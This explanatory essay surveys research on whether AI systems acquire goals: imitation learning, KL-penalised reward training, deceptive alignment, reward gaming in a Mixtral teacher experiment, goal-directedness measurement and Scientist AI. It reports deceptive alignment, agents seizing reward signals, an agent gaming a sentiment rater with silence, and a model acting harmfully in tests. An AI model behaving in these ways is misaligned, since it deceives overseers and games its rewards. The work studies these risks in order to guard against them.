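There are some grounds for expecting intelligence and moral understanding to develop together. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. Railton's evidence includes cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, a highly intelligent but immoral machine might be possible but hard to produce. The orthogonality thesis would then be true but much less alarming.

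Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and says that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb human values from text along with knowledge. He argues that a machine without such values couldn't tell what is relevant to a decision, and would face far more possibilities than any computer could search. This is a good reason to expect a capable language model to know what people care about, but a weaker reason to expect it to care about the same things, since a successful fraudster also needs to know what the victims value. Heylighen also says that a language model's goals come from its users' prompts. If so, the same model can pursue very different goals with the same abilities, which roughly fits the thesis.

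To test this directly, researchers could train several copies of one model towards different final goals, some of them harmless but strange. They would then compare the copies' abilities across many unrelated tasks and check whether each copy kept its goal after long reflection and in unfamiliar situations. If the copies with strange goals consistently became less capable, or drifted towards ordinary human goals, that would support Railton. If they stayed equally capable and kept their goals, it would be hard to maintain that intelligence brings good objectives with it. Häggström describes a possibility in between, in which only some final goals are stable and a reflective machine ends up with one of them. In that case, alignment researchers would need to find out which stable goals are good for people and start the machine close enough to one of those.

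## Do models trained to imitate people acquire objectives, and are they safer?

One way to start a machine with goals close to people's is to train it to imitate them. Developers already do this with language models, which they first train to predict human-written text and then train further with rewards. If imitation passes on people's goals along with their skills, it might solve much of the value alignment problem. But it might also give machines goals that only people should have.

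### Prediction first, reward second

In the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next in the text. The finished model continues a text the way its likely author would, whether that is a cook writing a recipe or a kidnapper writing a ransom note. Nobody has given it an objective in the standard model's sense, and it fits the imitation-based definition well.

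The second stage looks more like the objective-based definition, but developers usually hold the model back. When the reward comes from human feedback, training maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 10*. The usual penalty is based on a quantity called KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) × log [π(x) / π₀(x)]

Here π₀(x) is the probability that the reference model produces output x, and π(x) is the probability that the new model does. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically and very large if the new model often produces something the reference model almost never would.

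Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that training with this penalty amounts to updating a belief. The reference model supplies the starting probabilities and the reward serves as evidence. If r(x) is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy makes π(x) proportional to

π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/λ)

Suppose the reference model gives a blunt reply 90 per cent of the time and a polite one 10 per cent. The blunt reply has a reward of 0, the polite one has a reward of 1, and λ is 0.5. The weight of the polite reply rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × e², or about 0.74, while the weight of the blunt one stays at 0.9. The new model is therefore polite 0.74 / 1.64, or 45 per cent, of the time. Without the penalty, it would give the polite reply every time, which Korbak and Perez call distribution collapse. They conclude that reinforcement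 learning is a poor framework for thinking about how developers adjust language models.

Neither definition describes the result neatly. The model in the example doesn't maximise reward, because more than half its replies are still blunt, and it doesn't imitate people, because it is polite more often than they were, which was only a tenth of the time. Lambert adds that developers follow different practices when the reward comes from answers a computer can check, so the balance between imitation and reward varies between models.

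### Human goals in a machine

In *AI*, a talk on what happens if the field succeeds, Russell (2024) argued that the imitation stage is itself a source of goals. The people who wrote the training text had goals that helped determine what they wrote. By Occam's razor, the simplest way to imitate a system that pursues goals is likely to resemble that system, so training will probably give the model goals. These will be human goals, and Russell expects the model to pursue them for itself instead of helping people achieve them.

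His example is AI systems that try to persuade people to marry them. He calls this "a perfectly normal human goal, but a perfectly deviant machine goal". A machine that expressed this goal might do well in a Turing test, but nobody has a use for a machine with that goal.

A machine in an assistance game would help a politician win a race for mayor, whereas an imitator would copy the politician's behaviour, including trying to become mayor itself.

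Russell's argument makes it plausible that a good imitator represents people's goals, but gives less support to the claim that it adopts them. A novelist can predict what a jealous husband would do without being jealous. The training text also comes from millions of people with conflicting goals, so a model with one fixed set of human goals would predict most of their writing badly. A model would do better by working out from the context whose goals are relevant.

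A model that imitates people can cause harm if it is able to act, whether or not it has objectives of its own. For example, if a model connected to an email account continues a conversation in the role of a jealous husband, it may send the emails that a jealous husband would send.

### Why an imitator might be safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same resemblance between imitators and people. Michael Cohen is a researcher at Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter invented AIXI. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A machine that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and easy to tell from one. An advanced imitator will probably imitate well, so it probably won't do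 this.

According to this argument, improving the machine makes it safer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved nearly the opposite for machines that optimise an incomplete objective. The results differ because an imitator stops improving once nobody can distinguish it from a person, while the optimiser on the recommendation site keeps sacrificing whatever its objective leaves out.

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that imitators are nevertheless dangerous. In most of them, some part of the imitator takes over the whole for its own ends. For example, Yudkowsky suggested in 2023 that a machine that can simulate a person working out how to achieve something must contain the ability to work out means to ends. That ability might identify controlling people as the best means, and the machine would then try to control them.

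Cohen and Hutter reply that people plan rather lazily, so an accurate simulation of human planning doesn't need the exhaustive kind that would use every available resource to make success slightly more certain. They also point out that a planning routine only produces a plan. If its goal is to manufacture computers, it might list the emails to send and the payments to make, but no computers will appear until something acts on that list. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show that any part of the imitator would carry out the plan.

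The point about carrying out plans is weaker for language models that developers have connected to email, payment systems and other tools, because those models carry out what they write. The point about lazy planning still applies to them, as long as they imitate people and nobody has trained them to plan better than people do.

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described another possibility they called deceptive alignment. A neural network might come to contain an agent with its own goal. If the agent understood that training would alter it whenever the network made poor predictions, it could imitate people faithfully until training ended and then pursue its goal. Nobody could tell this network from an honest imitator by its outputs during training.

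Cohen and Hutter doubt that such an agent would form the necessary beliefs. Training favours whatever makes the next prediction accurate, and the network finishes computing each prediction before that prediction can affect anything outside the network. An agent that helped with predictions would not need to believe that it ran on a computer on Earth, or that the computer would still exist after the next adjustment.

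Cohen and Hutter also doubt that the agent would survive. Because the network imitates people well, another part of it must already work out what a person would do. During training, the agent's only useful decision is to let that answer through. A fixed "yes" would work equally well, so training would tend to remove the agent gradually and free its parameters for something more useful. They compare this to a network that can name the subject of a picture and the artist on a recording, but gradually loses its ability to recognise artists if it continues training only on pictures.

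They admit that this is not "a knockdown argument", because it depends on how developers build the network. The argument becomes more complicated if the same parameters are used for both the agent and the simulation of human behaviour. But Hubinger and colleagues had claimed only that deceptive alignment might happen, and their examples came from reinforcement learning, so the case against imitators was never very strong.

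Cohen and Hutter's conclusion concerns only extinction, which is a small part of safety. People commit fraud and blackmail each other, so a perfect imitator sometimes would too. A million copies of one capable person, working day and night, could also do things no individual has ever done, even if each copy behaved exactly like that person. Russell could therefore be right that imitators acquire unwelcome human goals, even if Cohen and Hutter are right that those goals are unlikely to end humanity.

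Their defence also applies only to machines trained purely to imitate. Cohen and Hutter contrast these with reinforcement learners that plan over the long term, which they consider a serious extinction risk, and they want regulators to restrict the spread of such planners without burdening imitators. Language models receive both kinds of training, so it matters how much of the imitator's safety remains once reward is added.

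### What happens when reward is added

The penalty for drifting away from the reference model ought to preserve some of that safety. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), written with Russell and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, shows how it can fail to do so. The paper assumes that the reward is imperfect, so that a policy earning nearly the maximum is likely to be bad, for example by seizing control of the reward signal.

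The penalty keeps the agent close to a model of trustworthy people, but this doesn't keep it close to the people themselves. Suppose a careful engineer would never delete the company's backups in an emergency. The model wasn't trained on this kind of emergency, so it gives deletion a probability of 0.1 per cent rather than zero. If the agent is certain to delete the backups, its divergence from the model is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, but its divergence from the engineer is infinite.

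Training a good imitator makes KL(engineer ‖ imitator) small. The penalty keeps KL(agent ‖ imitator) small. Neither puts any limit on KL(agent ‖ engineer).

One might expect more training data to solve this, but Cohen and colleagues prove that it helps very little, even for an ideal imitator. Their imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave, and gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, much as AIXI does with hypotheses about its environment. The proof goes roughly as follows:

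1. Choose an event E that has never happened, such as the first power cut at a new factory.
2. Take any hypothesis about how people behave. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until E happens, and afterwards predicts that people will act to get nearly the maximum reward.
3. If the variant's program is Δ bits longer, its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
4. Since E has never happened, the two hypotheses have made identical predictions. No amount of data has changed their relative weights.
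5. When E does happen, the agent can behave as the variant predicts. The imitator has always allowed for that behaviour, so the agent's total penalty is limited by Δ, however long it goes on.

If Δ is 20, the variant has about a millionth of the original's weight, and switching to it carries a penalty of about 14 nats. Leike and Hutter used a similar kind of hypothesis to trap AIXI in a poor policy.

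In symbols, for any value v below the highest the agent could expect, some policy π achieves more than v and satisfies

KL(π ‖ ξ) < c × [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h))]

- ξ is the imitator, and ξ(h) is the probability it gave to the history so far, h.
- U is the utility function, here the sum of rewards.
- K is complexity, as in Legg and Hutter's formula.
- d is a small constant for the code that searches for a good policy, and c converts the units.

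The amount of training data doesn't appear in this bound, but it has an indirect effect. With more data, more of the simple events have already occurred, so the simplest event still to come is more complex and the bound is higher. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the time. Developers of self-driving cars have a similar problem, since even very large driving datasets leave out road conditions that cars later encounter.

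This result is compatible with the imitator being safe on its own. With Δ at 20, an imitator acting alone would behave as the variant predicts only about once in a million times. Reward training, however, makes unlikely behaviour common when that behaviour earns high reward.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. One copy played a student, and the agent played a teacher. The agent earned more reward when a separate sentiment-rating program scored the student's replies as more positive. The researchers limited the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation to either 10 or 20 nats.

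With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing instead of acting as an encouraging teacher, and this led the student to say nothing too. The rating program gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5 out of 1, so a long exchange of empty replies scored well. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more of them. With 10 nats, it couldn't force complete silence, but it got a good part of the way there.

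The agent used most of its budget at the beginning, as in the proof. Once a conversation contains several silent turns, a text predictor assigns a high probability to more of them, so staying silent adds almost no penalty. When the researchers lengthened the conversation without increasing the budget, silent turns were at least as frequent as before. A developer who looked only at the average penalty per word would have seen it fall and might have concluded that the longer conversations were closer to normal.

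A budget of 10 nats is enough for the agent to make an outcome certain when the imitator gives it a probability of only 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. So the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the imitation of them. Another language model compared pairs of conversations and chose the original Mixtral over the 10-nat agent 85 per cent of the time, and over the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time.

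The experiment supports the claim that a reward-trained agent can push an imitator into simple, unlikely behaviour while incurring only a small penalty. It doesn't test the claim that behaviour close to the maximum reward is simple in general, because silence is simple whether or not it earns reward. The theorem also describes an ideal imitator that nobody can build, and the worst behaviour in the experiment was a teacher being rude.

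Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about what people would do and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns it. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than real people do. Suppose one hypothesis gives "repair" 70 per cent and "wait" 30 per cent, and another gives them 60 and 40. The imitator gives "repair" 60 per cent and "wait" 30, and asks a person for help the remaining 10 per cent of the time.

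An agent that stays close to this imitator must stay at least as close to the people it models. If people would never delete the backups, the agent can't either, however high the reward. Requests for help become rarer over time. However, nobody knows how to build a practical version for language models, and a machine tied to human behaviour may lack some of the abilities that would have made it better than people.

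### Measuring whether a model has a goal

These arguments depend on the goals a machine might have, so a way to measure those goals would help. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing a goal to something when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. They measure how much attributing the goal improves the prediction.

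Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Someone who knows nothing about its goals would give each direction a probability of one half. Someone who thinks it wants cheese can do better, by also allowing for how reliably it gets what it wants. The score is

average log probability of the mouse's choices, given the goal − log (1/2)

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction based on the goal also gives that move a probability of 80 per cent. The score is (0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2) + 0.69 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure reflects only how well the cheese explains the mouse's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues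 mention that a minus sign would fix this.

A low score might mean that the mouse doesn't want cheese or that it has a poor sense of smell. As with the child who guessed at the reasoning test, performance mixes ability with motivation. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate them by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

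Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

Researchers asked models to stack simulated blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks. Its measurements contained random errors, but it could measure each block as often as it liked. The researchers tested how well it could measure by separately asking it to estimate one block's height. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's measuring ability would allow 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm. The model achieves 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm improvement over random towers, so its goal-directedness is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

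Most of the models scored below 1. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but did not. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a real property of the models.

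Most of the tested models date from 2024, and newer agents, which can finish a week's work, presumably apply their abilities more steadily. Everitt and colleagues also measured only how well models pursued goals stated in the prompt. Their method can't detect a goal that a model picked up in training, and they point out that such a goal could explain a low score. For example, a model trained to keep its answers short might avoid measuring a block 20 times.

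Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found signs that something learned in training competes with the stated goal. They asked a small language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to navigate simple mazes. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When a maze had two equally short routes, the model picked up a key lying on one of them 67 per cent of the time.

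Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys in games usually help the player progress. This is a minor example of what Russell described, where a model picks up a human tendency by imitation that its task doesn't call for. The behavior could also be a habit without a goal, like reaching for a light switch during a power cut.

They also trained a second network to read the model's internal activity. Before the model began to reason, this network could recover a rough map of the maze, with about 75 per cent of the squares correct. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on this map. Many failures therefore seem to come from an inaccurate map rather than from not pursuing the goal. But changing one layer of the activity used to recover the map didn't change the model's moves, so nobody has shown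 that the model uses the map to choose them.

### Who decides what counts as a goal?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measurement of this kind can be objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, a full stomach or something yellow. All four descriptions fit what the mouse did, so the researcher has to choose one. MacDermott and colleagues' score depends on the utility function the researcher tests, so Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that it measures how well a description fits a system, not a property of the system alone.

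Examining a model's internals may not reveal its objective, because different systems may pursue the same goal by different internal means. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is limited evidence against Arghal and colleagues' method, which reads a model's activity while it works on a known maze, because that activity might reveal what the parameters alone don't.

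Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They would rather watch agents interact in realistic simulations, without first deciding what the agents' goals are.

Their objection matters most when different descriptions predict different behaviour. If all the cheese in the tests is yellow, nobody can tell whether the mouse seeks cheese or yellow things. The difference doesn't matter until the maze contains something like a yellow sponge, and a researcher can test for it by adding one. The test doesn't show what the mouse "really" wants in a deeper sense, but it does show which description will keep predicting its behaviour, which is more useful to know for safety.

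Asking the model about its objectives is less reliable. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that an Anthropic model frequently took actions in tests that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people. This mismatch is similar to the one between written reasoning and shortcuts in Google's training run.

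The evidence so far suggests that language models pursue stated goals well enough for those goals to predict much of what they do, and that training sometimes leads them away from those goals. It doesn't show that they have stable goals of their own that they carry from task to task. The tests used small worlds and either older or smaller models, so they can't rule out such goals in the most capable models.

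### Prediction without goals

Bengio and several colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers avoid the problem by building a system with no goals of its own, which they call a Scientist AI. It would explain the world rather than act in it. One part would produce theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track the uncertainty in their results.

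If someone asks whether a new drug is safe, a Scientist AI should give the probability that it is. A model that imitates people would instead produce what a person would be likely to write, which could be a guess, a sales pitch or a lie. In his 2024 talk, Russell suggested a more limited system that would only choose the next valid step in a proof. It could give its users only the true consequences of what they had told it, but he thought it would still be enormously valuable.

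Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. At first this seems to be a problem for plans to build only a predictive model, because that might be impossible if such models and capable agents always occurred together.

The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a lever makes a lamp flash with a probability that only the agent has had the chance to learn. Someone offers the agent a choice between two goals for the next ten pulls, "at most two flashes" and "more than two", and it chooses "more than two". Offered "at most three" or "more than three", it chooses "at most three". If the agent usually picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, the probability of a flash must be roughly 0.3. Longer sequences of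 pulls give a more precise estimate.

The theorem limits the error for every probability P in the environment:

|estimate − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Here n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequences the agent can handle, and the agent's chance of achieving any goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when n is 11, 0.075 when n is 101, and 0.024 when n is 1,001. An agent that is good at long tasks must therefore have learned a lot about how its world works, however its designers built it.

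The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, that the environment has a finite number of states, and that its rules don't change. Real environments rarely meet these conditions. But in a small simulated world with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. They also proved that an agent whose goals cover only the immediate result of its next action needn't contain a model.

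None of this shows that a predictive model must belong to an agent. A taxi driver who can reach any address must know the streets, but a street map contains the same information and isn't an agent. The theorem is therefore compatible with a Scientist AI. It doesn't show that anyone can build one, or that training a very accurate predictor will never produce goals as a side effect. Richens and colleagues also emphasise that it doesn't show that agents use the models they contain for planning.

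The theorem may even help a project of this kind. Richens and colleagues suggest that if a capable agent's choices contain a model of the world, people might extract that model and use it to check the agent's plans, though the method would need to work on a far larger scale.

A good predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. A short program could list the available actions, use the predictor to estimate the outcome of each, score those outcomes and carry out the action with the highest score. The combined system would have whatever objective its builder had written into the score, even though the predictor itself would still have no goals.
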